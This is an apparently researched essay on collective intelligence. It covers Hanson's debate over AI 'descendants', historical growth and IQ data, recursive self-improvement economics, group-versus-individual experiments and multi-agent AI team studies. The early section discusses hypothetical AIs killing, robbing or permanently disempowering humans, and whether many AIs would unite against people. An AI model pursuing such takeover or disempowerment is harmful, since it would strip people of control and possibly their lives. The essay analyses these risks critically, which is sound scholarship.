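Either result of the test is awkward for Hanson's position. If the Greeks would be horrified even on reflection, following their example means accepting a future that would horrify us on reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good. If they would approve, human values have changed in ways that earlier people could come to accept, and our human descendants may be less alien than Hanson says.

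That second result might not extend to AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson about a novel in which Plato returns to the present and quickly adopts modern views. Aaronson thought this implausible, but suggested that after ten years Plato might find the modern world ordinary. Hanson replied that many people would say Plato could adapt only because he is human. He added that AIs will start close to us because we are making them from our culture. That makes some agreement more likely at first, but he expects them to become very strange in time.

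### Being replaced and being killed

The fear that AI will kill people who are alive when it takes over seems different in kind from a fear that values will change. Aristotle might have hated the modern world, but he died more than two thousand years before most of the changes that might have upset him.

In Lantz's account, Aaronson makes a related distinction between wanting one's own group to dominate and only wanting it to continue to exist. He expects far more people to accept the second wish as reasonable. Some people who build AI also distinguish losing control from extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects humans to lose control permanently to a superintelligence. The employee does not want this, but he prefers it to what he fears most, "that we might all die".

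Hanson hopes that the older minds could retire and live on their investments. In Quillette he points out that working adults could kill today's retired people and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because the law would punish them, not because they are too kind. They would also have to fear that another group might later do the same to them. AIs could therefore leave us alone without loving us or sharing our values.

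He makes the same point about emigrants, who should care more about whether their new country's courts protect property than about whether its people share their values. Aaronson replied that a Jewish person thinking of returning to Europe in the 1930s would have needed to know what a country's people believed, even if its laws were acceptable at the time, because the laws could change.

Another weakness of the comparison with pensioners is that workers expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to protect the old, but no AI expects to become a human. Hanson could reply that each AI expects newer ones to overtake it, so it has a reason to defend the property of the obsolete. That reason would hold only if AIs thought that robbing humans would endanger their own property.

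It also requires several AIs with some power over one another. A single AI that had defeated everyone would have no later revolution to fear, so the third of Hanson's differences matters most here. If there are many AIs, they may not unite against us. A reader of Carlsmith's essay observes that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group, and each new conspirator might reveal the plot.

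Hanson argues that a few murderous AIs would not matter much if the rest could overrule them. A reader of *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* shares many of his worries but disagrees on this point, because AIs that want to wipe out humanity have to succeed only once, while its defenders have to win every time. The reader says wildlife conservation gets depressing for the same reason.

Hanson also argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but generous to descendants, even very different ones. He counts AIs as descendants because they inherit our culture, though not our DNA. One reply to an earlier version of the argument, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, was that people could just as well call a computer virus or the design of a nuclear weapon our child. Even if AIs do count as descendants, this tendency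 might explain why humans would be generous to them, but our safety would depend on how they treated us.

Retirement also requires savings. Hanson divides the future world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else, which includes almost everybody today. If AI suddenly took over most work, this last group would lose most of their wealth, and he accepts that without enough charity most humans might starve. People could die because AI had replaced them, even if no AI tried to kill anyone.

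His remedy is insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. Courts would still have to enforce the policies, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation. They would no longer need it if AI took most jobs.

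## How far and how fast collective capability has grown

Hanson's argument about future humans depends on how fast societies have changed, and Bostrom's remark about the Pleistocene on how much they have advanced. Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford University, has tried to measure both over the last 16,000 years.

*Social Development* (Morris, 2010) defines social development as a group's ability to "master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done". Morris wanted to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world, so he scores only two regions, West and East, using the most developed part of each at every date. For the West, that part is south-west Asia in 14,000 BC, the Mediterranean basin in 1300 and the United States in 2000.

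Morris's index adds up scores for four traits: energy capture, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. Energy capture covers all the energy a person uses each day as food, fuel and raw materials. The population of the largest city stands in for organisation. The region that did better on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and Morris scales every other score in proportion. An American in 2000 used about 230,000 kilocalories a day, which scores 250 points. Morris estimates 27,000 for the Western core in 1300, which scores 29.42.

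| Western score | 14,000 BC | AD 100 | 1300 | 1800 | 2000 | Growth from 1300 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 4.36 | 33.78 | 29.42 | 41.41 | 250.00 | 8.5 times |
| Organisation | 0.00 | 9.36 | 3.75 | 8.43 | 156.37 | 42 times |
| War-making | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 250.00 | about 2,800 times |
| Information technology | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 250.00 | about 6,000 times |
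| Total | 4.36 | 43.30 | 33.31 | 50.63 | 906.37 | 27 times |

Measured by total score, the West was 27 times as developed in 2000 as in 1300, and about 200 times as developed as in 14,000 BC. Progress was far from steady, since the Roman Empire scored higher than the West did in 1300. The East also scored higher than the West in 1300, with 40.34 points.

The last column shows how much the answer depends on the choice of trait. Morris gives the four traits equal weight, but Currie (2014) points out in *Developing Scales of Development* that energy capture generally supplies 75 per cent or more of the total. In 1300 it supplied 88 per cent, because the other scores were close to zero. By 2000 its share had fallen to 28 per cent, and more than half of the total came from weapons and information technology. Taking logarithms of the scores before adding them reduces this imbalance, and Morris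 found much the same pattern when he did so. Currie adds that city populations alone, which he considers the best measured of the four, show a similar pattern for East and West.

Currie also objects that Morris sometimes scores regions by comparing them with each other, for example by rating the armies of Ming China against those of the Habsburgs and Ottomans, so the index partly assumes what it is supposed to measure. That matters for Morris's question about why the West dominates, but less for a comparison between 1300 and 2000. Currie's other objection is that a single scale cannot show whether societies developed along different routes, or whether an earlier one was better at something, which is a more serious problem here.

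Morris thinks his scores are probably within 10 per cent of the truth and certainly within 20. Errors of that size could change which region was ahead, but they make little difference to the gap between eras. Even if the score for 1300 should be 20 per cent higher and the score for 2000 20 per cent lower, the West still became 18 times as developed between those years.

Information technology is the trait closest to collective intelligence. Morris estimates how many people could read, write and do arithmetic, and how well, then multiplies the result by a factor for their equipment. Japan gets 30 points for skills in 1900, multiplied by 0.01 because it had almost no electrical communications. In 2000 it gets 100 points, multiplied by 1.89, so its score rises 630-fold, from 0.3 to 189. The skills points rise slightly more than threefold, and the rest of the increase comes from a multiplier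 that Morris had to choose. He warns that modern Japan's higher score does not mean its people are smarter than medieval Japanese people were.

### The price of light

The economist William Nordhaus avoided the problem of weighting by following one product. In a study published in the 1990s, he calculated how long an average worker had to work to buy a thousand lumen-hours of light, roughly what a 75-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour. The time fell from about 5.4 hours in 1800, with tallow candles, to less than half a second in 1992, with a compact fluorescent lamp. An hour's work therefore bought about 45,000 times as much light in 1992 as in 1800.

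Nordhaus also estimated how much work it took to buy light in Babylon in about 1750 BC. He bought an ancient oil lamp, burned sesame oil in it and measured the light. He estimated that a Babylonian labourer would have had to work for more than 41 hours to buy the same amount of light. The labour needed to buy a given amount of light therefore fell by a factor of about eight in the 3,500 years before 1800, and by a factor of 45,000 in the two centuries after.

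These figures combine the effects of better lamps, cheaper energy and higher wages, and they compare nearly the same thing at each date. They measure what a society could do for an ordinary worker, not how clever the worker was.

Light is also an unusually favourable example. A live performance of a Haydn string quartet takes four musicians about as long now as it did in 1800, so on that measure there has been hardly any progress. For antibiotics the ratio would be infinite, because no amount of work could have bought them in 1800. Anyone who claims that modern civilisation outperforms an earlier one in nearly all domains has to consider domains like live music as well as lighting.

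### How much of the gap lies in individuals

The best evidence that individuals have become more capable is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over generations. The usual figure of three points a decade is an average over whole tests. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reviews meta-analyses in which fluid intelligence, measured with unfamiliar puzzles, rose by three to four points a decade, and crystallised intelligence, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, rose by two. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* gives a total rise of about 30 points between 1909 and 2013.

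Taken literally, this means the average person in 1909 would score about 70 by 2013 standards, roughly the level at which psychologists start to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Flynn thought this conclusion was absurd. Our great-grandparents ran farms and businesses, and they easily followed the rules of baseball.

In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn pointed out that the gains were uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained nearly 24 points on a subtest called Similarities but only about two on Arithmetic. Children taking Similarities answer questions such as what dogs and rabbits have in common. The best answer is that both are mammals. Flynn suggested that somebody in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true and was probably more useful to know. In his view, schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract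 categories and reason about hypothetical cases. He called this putting on "scientific spectacles", and thought it had raised their test scores.

Later research mostly supports him. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened. A general rise in intelligence would not obviously weaken those correlations, so the gains may come from more specialised skills. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats Dworak and colleagues' point that younger people do better on these tests without being "smarter" in practice, and notes that some skills, such as rote calculation, have declined. But the contrast between puzzles and knowledge may be too simple. *To g or Not to g?* (2026), which used tests of American twins aged 7 to 15, found gains in both, with no clear division between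 them at the level of subtests.

In some countries, IQ scores have stopped rising or started to fall. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* reports that Danish scores peaked in the early 1990s, and researchers have since found declines in Norway, Austria and the United States. German pupils did worse on tests of fluid intelligence in 2022 than in 2012. One possible explanation is that better nutrition and medical care have already raised scores as much as they can. Denmark's economy continued to grow after its scores began to fall, so a society can become more capable while its members' scores fall.

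Genes cannot explain much of this. In 2018 the Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers who had taken the same military test in different years. They found both the rise and the later fall in scores within families, so a change in who was having children could not be the main cause.

Brains seem to have changed little over longer periods too. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and two colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology reported that human brains had reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago and their present shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But in a 2024 study of ancient DNA, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues found that genetic variants now associated with higher test scores and more schooling had become more common in western Eurasia since the end of the last ice age. They warned that these associations come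 from modern industrial societies and may be a poor guide to what the variants did for early farmers.

*How intelligent are we?*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, argues that humans are close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, and that there may be a great deal of room above us. Its reasoning is that evolution is slow and civilisation is only about 12,000 years old, so civilisation must have begun almost as soon as our ancestors were intelligent enough to build it. But people had brains of modern size for more than a quarter of a million years before anyone farmed. They may have needed a warmer and steadier climate, or more neighbours to learn from, rather than more intelligence.

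Intelligence far above the human level may still be possible. We cannot use the historical record to estimate how far, because nearly all the growth in collective capability it covers came from people with much the same brains.

### From foraging to industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) estimates how quickly the world economy grew over two million years. Hanson's preferred model has three periods of exponential growth, with output doubling every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years under farming. The model predicts that the doubling time under industry will eventually fall to 6.3 years, while a simpler version predicts 15 years.

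The first two figures in effect measure population. No records of output survive from those periods, so Hanson adapted a series in which DeLong had estimated output from the number of people, assuming that most lived close to subsistence. A doubling of output in the Stone Age therefore means that about twice as many people were alive. This shows that humans had found ways to feed more people, but not that they had become better at anything else.

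In the model, the economy grew more than a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. If another such jump followed, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another jump. There is good reason for caution, because two or three past jumps are a small sample, and the same method, applied to the timing of the next jump, gave the dates 1976 and 1996, which both passed without one.

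The doubling time of world output has not moved towards 6.3 years either. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings, including one that took 600 years and ended in 1570. The next two took 200 and 100 years. By 1900 a doubling took 40 years. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975, and the one after it took 20. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calculates that output doubled again between 2000 and 2019. Growth accelerated enormously for several centuries but has slowed slightly in the last fifty years.

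Researchers disagree about whether the acceleration before 1900 was one event or part of a much older trend. The recent slowdown might be a pause if growth has always sped up as the economy became larger, but there is less reason to expect another acceleration if industrialisation was a single jump. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) found that a single jump fits the evidence at least as well as the older trend does, and that most of the early data are nearly worthless. For example, one influential study's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

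A commenter on Garfinkel's post agreed about the early data but argued that the most reliable figures, which begin in about 1500, show growth speeding up over several centuries, which is hard to describe as one jump. A model with three separate periods also has more adjustable parameters, so a good fit to the past is weaker evidence for it. The evidence cannot settle this dispute, but both sides accept that growth became much faster between 1500 and 1900.

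### Civilisation as the thing that improves itself

All this growth happened without anyone redesigning their own brain. François Chollet and Ted Chiang take this as a reason to doubt that a single machine could improve itself explosively.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that most of what we call a person's intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. None of the billions of humans who have lived has designed anything more intelligent than a human. Civilisation does improve itself, but Chollet thinks its progress is roughly steady, because each advance makes the next one harder and larger groups are harder to coordinate. For example, he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, when there were far more physicists.

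In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), Chiang gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. A compiler that produces faster programs can translate its own code and so make itself faster. Repeating this achieves nothing, and any further gain depends on somebody thinking of a better compiler. Chiang accepts that civilisation improves itself in a stronger sense, because inventions such as Arabic numerals help people think of further inventions.

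*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, gives the best evidence for Chollet's claim that progress gets harder. They calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

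But diminishing returns do not by themselves prevent explosive growth. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations* observes that humanity has faced them for centuries, including those in which it advanced most, and that "compared to hunter-gatherers, we might as well be a Singularity". A model by the economist Charles Jones shows how both can be true. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. New technology then appears at the rate

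L^λ × A^(1−β),

where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If λ and β are both 1, a society that doubles its technology needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down. If the number rises fast enough, growth speeds up even though each idea is harder to find than the last.

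For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people who could come up with new ideas. That loop could explain why growth became about fifty times faster between the farming era and today. It broke down in the twentieth century, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that birth rates might no longer limit growth if machines could replace human labour, since factories can produce computers much faster than families can raise researchers.

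Chollet's description of progress as steady therefore fits recent decades but not the last thousand years. In the industrial revolution, a self-improving system sped up dramatically while human brains stayed much the same.

It also began in Britain, which had only about 1 per cent of the world's population in 1800. A commenter on Garfinkel's post describes how AI could produce similarly local growth. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, nobody would notice it in the world's growth figures while it was tiny. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would add ten. Civilisation as a whole would still be improving itself, but most of the improvement would come from one part. Chollet and Chiang therefore cannot rule out a local explosion just by pointing out that self-improvement has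 so far been collective. This does not show that one machine could do it alone, since Britain relied on cotton and food from abroad and an automated sector would also rely on others at first.

If research productivity is falling simply because the remaining ideas are harder, AI researchers will have the same problem. But the commenter on *Superintelligence 5* who blamed the organisation of science pointed out that scientists in a field can read only so many papers, so the number of widely read authors grows much more slowly than the number of scientists. AI systems that could read every paper might partly escape this limit.

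### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, but that does not necessarily make the research much faster. Suppose an AI system did a quarter of every project instantly, while people did the rest one step at a time at their old pace. Each project would still take three quarters as long as before, so research would speed up by about a third.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They start from Jones's model and let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. By one measure, this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They then add a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which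 help find still better algorithms.

Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 per cent, counting both loops. If β is 0.6, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency would increase the flow by only 0.4 per cent without help from AI, and progress would gradually slow down. For progress to accelerate, AI would have to add more than another 0.6 per cent. AI has the same role in this model that population growth had in the farming era.

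Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since companies launched coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. That figure seems to be rising. They call the calculation rough, with great uncertainty in both the data and the model.

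This is a more direct test than anything in the history of civilisation, and so far its result agrees with Chollet and Chiang. But they thought runaway improvement by a machine was unlikely in general, whereas the model gives a threshold for it that AI might cross within a few years. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee runaway improvement, contrary to what Good assumed in 1965, because ideas might still get harder to find faster than AI improved. A shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could also weaken the loop.

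An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become very good at making algorithms more efficient without becoming much better at medicine or law, in which case most of the economy would change more slowly than the AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what they spend on staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

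## Which tasks groups do better than their members

A human group may far outperform its members at one kind of work and be no better than they are at another. If groups outperformed their members on every kind of task, and kept gaining as they grew, a large enough society would be superintelligent in the full sense. But if groups gain only on tasks that can be divided into parts, a society of any size could still be no better than one good mind at everything else.

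### Puzzles, crosswords and twenty questions

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave students puzzles to solve alone or in groups of four. In one puzzle, three married couples must cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the men can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there too. On the first three puzzles, individuals produced 5 correct solutions in 63 attempts and groups produced 8 in 15.

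Group members often caught each other's mistakes. Nobody solved Shaw's last two problems, but according to AI Impacts, most of the suggestions that groups rejected while trying were wrong, and usually someone other than the person who made the suggestion rejected it.

However, a group of four has four chances of including somebody who could have solved the puzzle alone. If 8 per cent of individuals succeed, about 28 per cent of groups of four will contain at least one such person, and the others only have to recognise the answer. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon made this point in 1955. Shaw's groups had a higher success rate, 53 per cent, but there were only five groups.

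Donald Taylor and William Faust (1952) had 105 students play twenty questions alone, in pairs or in fours. Pairs and fours both needed fewer questions and less time than individuals. Groups of four failed less often than pairs, but they were no quicker and asked as many questions. This makes sense because a good question depends on the previous answer, so extra players cannot ask questions in parallel. Individuals used the least labour, since a pair that takes six minutes uses twelve minutes of people's time.

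Robert Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. People can solve different clues separately and check their answers against the crossing letters. In a new grid, every word restricts the words that can go next to it.

Groups can also gain by averaging. In 1924 Kate Gordon asked people to judge weights and found that the average of many judgements was more accurate than a typical individual's, and that larger groups did better. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, so it does not help when everyone makes the same mistake. In 1300, for example, most physicians wrongly believed that bleeding helped patients, so combining the opinions of a thousand of them would probably not have corrected the error.

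### Twenty tasks in one experiment

Most of these experiments used only a few tasks, which may be why researchers still disagree about when groups do better. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) used twenty. They recruited 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six, with each task at three levels of complexity. They compared each group with the same number of people who had worked separately.

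Groups did better than an average member of the comparison set on 19 of the 20 tasks, but better than its best member on only 5. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 per cent better.

The best predictor of a group's success was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Groups did well at making words out of letters, because anyone can see whether the result is a word. They had no advantage over the best individual at writing advertisements, where they spent their time discussing which one was appealing, and they did especially badly at moral reasoning. It also helped if a task could be divided among members, but less.

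In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals*, Hu observes that people often expect groups to be best at ambiguous problems because they combine different perspectives. She thinks combining perspectives also makes groups inefficient and can lead to conflict.

Harder tasks did not consistently favour groups either. In a task of assigning students to rooms, small groups' advantage over an average individual grew as the problem became more complex. In Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, groups did worse relative to individuals as the game got harder.

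If societies are like these groups, civilisation should be furthest ahead in fields where people can test an answer, such as medicine and engineering, and least ahead in fields like preaching and politics. The physician from Bologna would have noticed roughly this pattern. But the comparison probably understates what societies can do, because the groups' tasks were short and needed little training, whereas much of a hospital's advantage comes from people who have spent years learning different skills.

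A society can also let people work separately. In one task, groups thought of 1.6 times as many ways to sort foods into categories as the best individual did. Three people as good as that individual, working separately, could have produced three times as many if none of their ideas overlapped.

### Whether some groups are better at everything

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence, or *g*. In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and had each group solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements and negotiate over limited resources.

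Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the rest. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the differences between groups and also predicted how well they played draughts against a computer. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions in people's faces and took more equal turns in conversation.

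Three studies of 312 people by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) gave a very different result. Members' IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and taking turns had no effect. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found that *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other tasks, so it accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation for members' IQ was even lower, at 0.06, but according to *High-performing teams* this figure comes from only five samples. *High-performing teams* also cites a review which found that a single factor applied only to well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Woolley and other colleagues found the factor again in a 2021 analysis of 1,356 groups, so the question is still open.

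Even if *c* exists, it compares groups with each other, so the best committee in a city might still make worse decisions than its cleverest member would alone. *Collective intelligence in teams* separates research on *c* from research on "synergy", which is about whether a group gains from working together.

### Kasparov against the World

Chess is a hard test for a group because the players have to agree on one move at a time. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries did. Each side had about a day to choose a move. Four players aged 14 to 19 publicly recommended moves for the World team, people debated them on a message board, and the team played whichever move got the most votes.

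Microsoft, which hosted the game, added the four analysts because it feared a rout. Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996.

The new crowd did much better. Its tenth move, discovered by the 15-year-old analyst Irina Krush, had never been played in a recorded game. Krush then collected the message board's suggestions and refutations in one growing tree of possible moves, so that people did not repeat each other's work. Stronger players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began sending her their ideas. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

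Computers later proved that the position after the 50th move was a draw with best play. On the 54th, Krush and others on the message board preferred to give up a pawn, while the other three analysts split between two moves that would each have kept the draw. Voters chose to give up the pawn, which lost the game. Krush's advice for the 58th move arrived late because of an email mix-up, and on the 59th somebody stuffed the ballot in favour of a deliberate blunder, so Microsoft threw the votes out. The World resigned in October, after 62 moves and four months.

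Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. He sometimes consulted two assistants, and he later admitted that he had been reading the World's message board. He could not have read a single opponent's thoughts this way, because that opponent would have kept them to himself.

The World played far better than its average voter could have, mainly because its members could explore different lines of play separately. But they still had to choose each move together. On the 54th move, some of them had the right answer, but nobody could prove it to the others in time.

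### The Polymath project

A group of mathematicians can settle disagreements by checking each other's proofs. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together in public. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which can be explained using noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. With enough dimensions, any set containing a fixed share of the squares, however small, must include a complete line. Two mathematicians had proved this in 1991 by indirect methods, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

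Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. He said that compared with ordinary research, the collaboration felt like driving a car instead of pushing it. The group published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

Anyone could join, and the contributors included a schoolteacher as well as Gowers and Terence Tao, who have both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The project therefore shows how quickly talented people can work when they share half-finished ideas, but it does not show that a large number of less talented people could do the same.

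But a later Polymath project stalled on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences of plus and minus ones. Tao solved it in 2015 by combining a step that the group had worked out with a recent result by two other mathematicians. The group's progress still needed one exceptional person to see how to finish the proof.

### The part of a job that nobody can share

Most jobs include some steps that have to follow one another. Suppose a report takes one person 100 days to write. Twenty of those days go on such steps, and the other 80 on work that people can share equally. With n people, the report takes

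20 + 80/n days.

Suppose a job takes one person 100 days, of which 20 days' work can't be shared and the rest can be split evenly. Four people finish in 40 days and sixteen in 25, but no group can finish in less than 20, so a group can be at most five times as fast as one person. In general, if a fraction s of a job can't be shared, a group can be at most 1/s times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it is the limit on serial speed that Yudkowsky described for corporations.

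People also have to talk to each other. Suppose every pair of colleagues adds a tenth of a day to the project. Ten people form 45 pairs, so they finish in 32.5 days, which is about the fastest a group of any size can manage. Forty people form 780 pairs and need 100 days, as long as one person would take alone.

If everyone reports to a coordinator instead, which takes a tenth of a day per person, the best group size rises to about 28 people, who finish in just under 26 days. This may be one reason large organisations have managers.

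These calculations are about finishing a fixed job sooner. A society more often uses extra people to do more jobs, or larger ones. Ten thousand engineers can work on thousands of machines at once, even though they can't write one report in an afternoon. Much of the growth in collective capability has come this way.

### Teams of AI agents

Training and communication take up much of a human group's time. Copies of an AI model start with the same skills and can exchange messages in seconds. If the time spent on these were the main thing that limited group performance, teams of AI agents should do well at almost everything.

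Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They organised the teams in four ways, including with a coordinator and with no contact between agents. To make the comparison fair, they gave a single agent about as much total computing as a whole team.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Success rate of the best kind of team | Relative change, best kind of team | Relative change, worst kind of team |
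|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent. They gained most in financial analysis, where one agent could read the news while another went through a company's filings and a third looked at its operations. They lost most in Minecraft, where a player makes objects from raw materials and each step changes what is possible next. A single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and make the object. A team divided these steps among different agents and used much of its computing on messages between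 them.

Grace suggested in *Superintelligence 5* that anything a group can do, a comparably sped-up individual can do at least as well. A group may benefit from its members' different approaches, but she pointed out that one fast mind could try those approaches in turn. The financial analysis result is evidence against her suggestion, at least for the agents of 2025, because a single agent with a similar amount of computing searched too narrowly.

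Better agents may not have this weakness. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is a rough rule, and the best teams in the office tasks were exceptions. If it holds, teams may become less useful for a given task as individual models improve.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law by giving twenty small programming jobs to teams of up to five copies of a model. They varied how many of the jobs depended on others. As the law predicts, teams gained most when eighteen of the jobs were independent and almost nothing when sixteen depended on one another. Teams built from two of the three models tested fell clearly short of the law's limit even in the easiest case.

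Coordination was a problem too. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided the jobs among themselves, the median fell to 0.88, which is slower than a single agent. They overwrote each other's files, started jobs before the parts they needed were ready, and sent some messages that contained only encouragement. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

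Even with jobs assigned in advance, teams were inefficient at work that had to be done in order. On the most sequential jobs, they processed nearly six times as much text as a single agent but finished only 13 per cent faster.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some cases that number keeps rising as the team grows, and in others it reaches a hard ceiling. (Max Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too.)

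If a team averages its members' estimates, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.2, a standard statistical formula implies that a hundred agents are only as accurate as 4.8 independent ones. No number of agents can be more accurate than 5 independent ones. Developers could raise this limit by using different models, much as a company might hire people with different training.

Developers can also make every agent in a team think faster, which no company can do with its staff. If each agent ran ten times as fast as a person, the 20 days of work that can't be divided among members would take two. The record of human groups on such work is therefore weak evidence of how well a team of fast agents would do.

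## Whether values changed by learning or by drift

Moral reasoning was one of the tasks on which small groups performed worst compared with their best member. A similar weakness would disqualify a whole civilisation only if a superintelligence has to be wise. Bostrom required wisdom in 1998 but not in 2014, when he wrote that his definition of collective superintelligence "does not even imply that the more collectively intelligent society is wiser".

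The later definition is more useful for warnings, because a system that can outmanoeuvre every government is dangerous even if its aims are foolish. The earlier one is closer to what people mean when they wonder whether their ancestors would admire them. If wisdom counts, today's humanity is superintelligent relative to the humanity of 1300 only if it has also become much better at getting the important things right. That depends partly on whether its values have improved.

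Wisdom is an ability, and a society can end up with better values by luck, just as a pupil can guess the answer to a sum. To judge whether a society has become wiser, we therefore also need to know how its values changed. People who gave up a custom for reasons their ancestors would have accepted on reflection had learned something. If they gave it up only because their circumstances changed, or because a foreign navy forced them to, the change could be value drift, even if we are glad of it.

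### Reformers, runaways and moral learning

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that humanity has gradually been discovering moral truths. He calls values liberal if they treat people as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual and oppose needless violence and coercion. Societies have become much more liberal in this sense. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Slavery, which Aristotle defended and the Bible regulated, is now illegal everywhere.

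Huemer doesn't think these changes in values could be random, because they fit together, have continued in one direction for centuries and have reached almost every country. He compares them to astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela coming to agree about the age of the Earth.

In Huemer's account, a few people at any time are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's mistakes, though nobody has to see the whole truth. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that states should tolerate other religions, but he made an exception for atheists, whose oaths he thought worthless. Once people had accepted Locke's kind of toleration, later reformers could extend it more easily. Huemer expects reformers to win such arguments because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to have more influence, for example as writers or professors.

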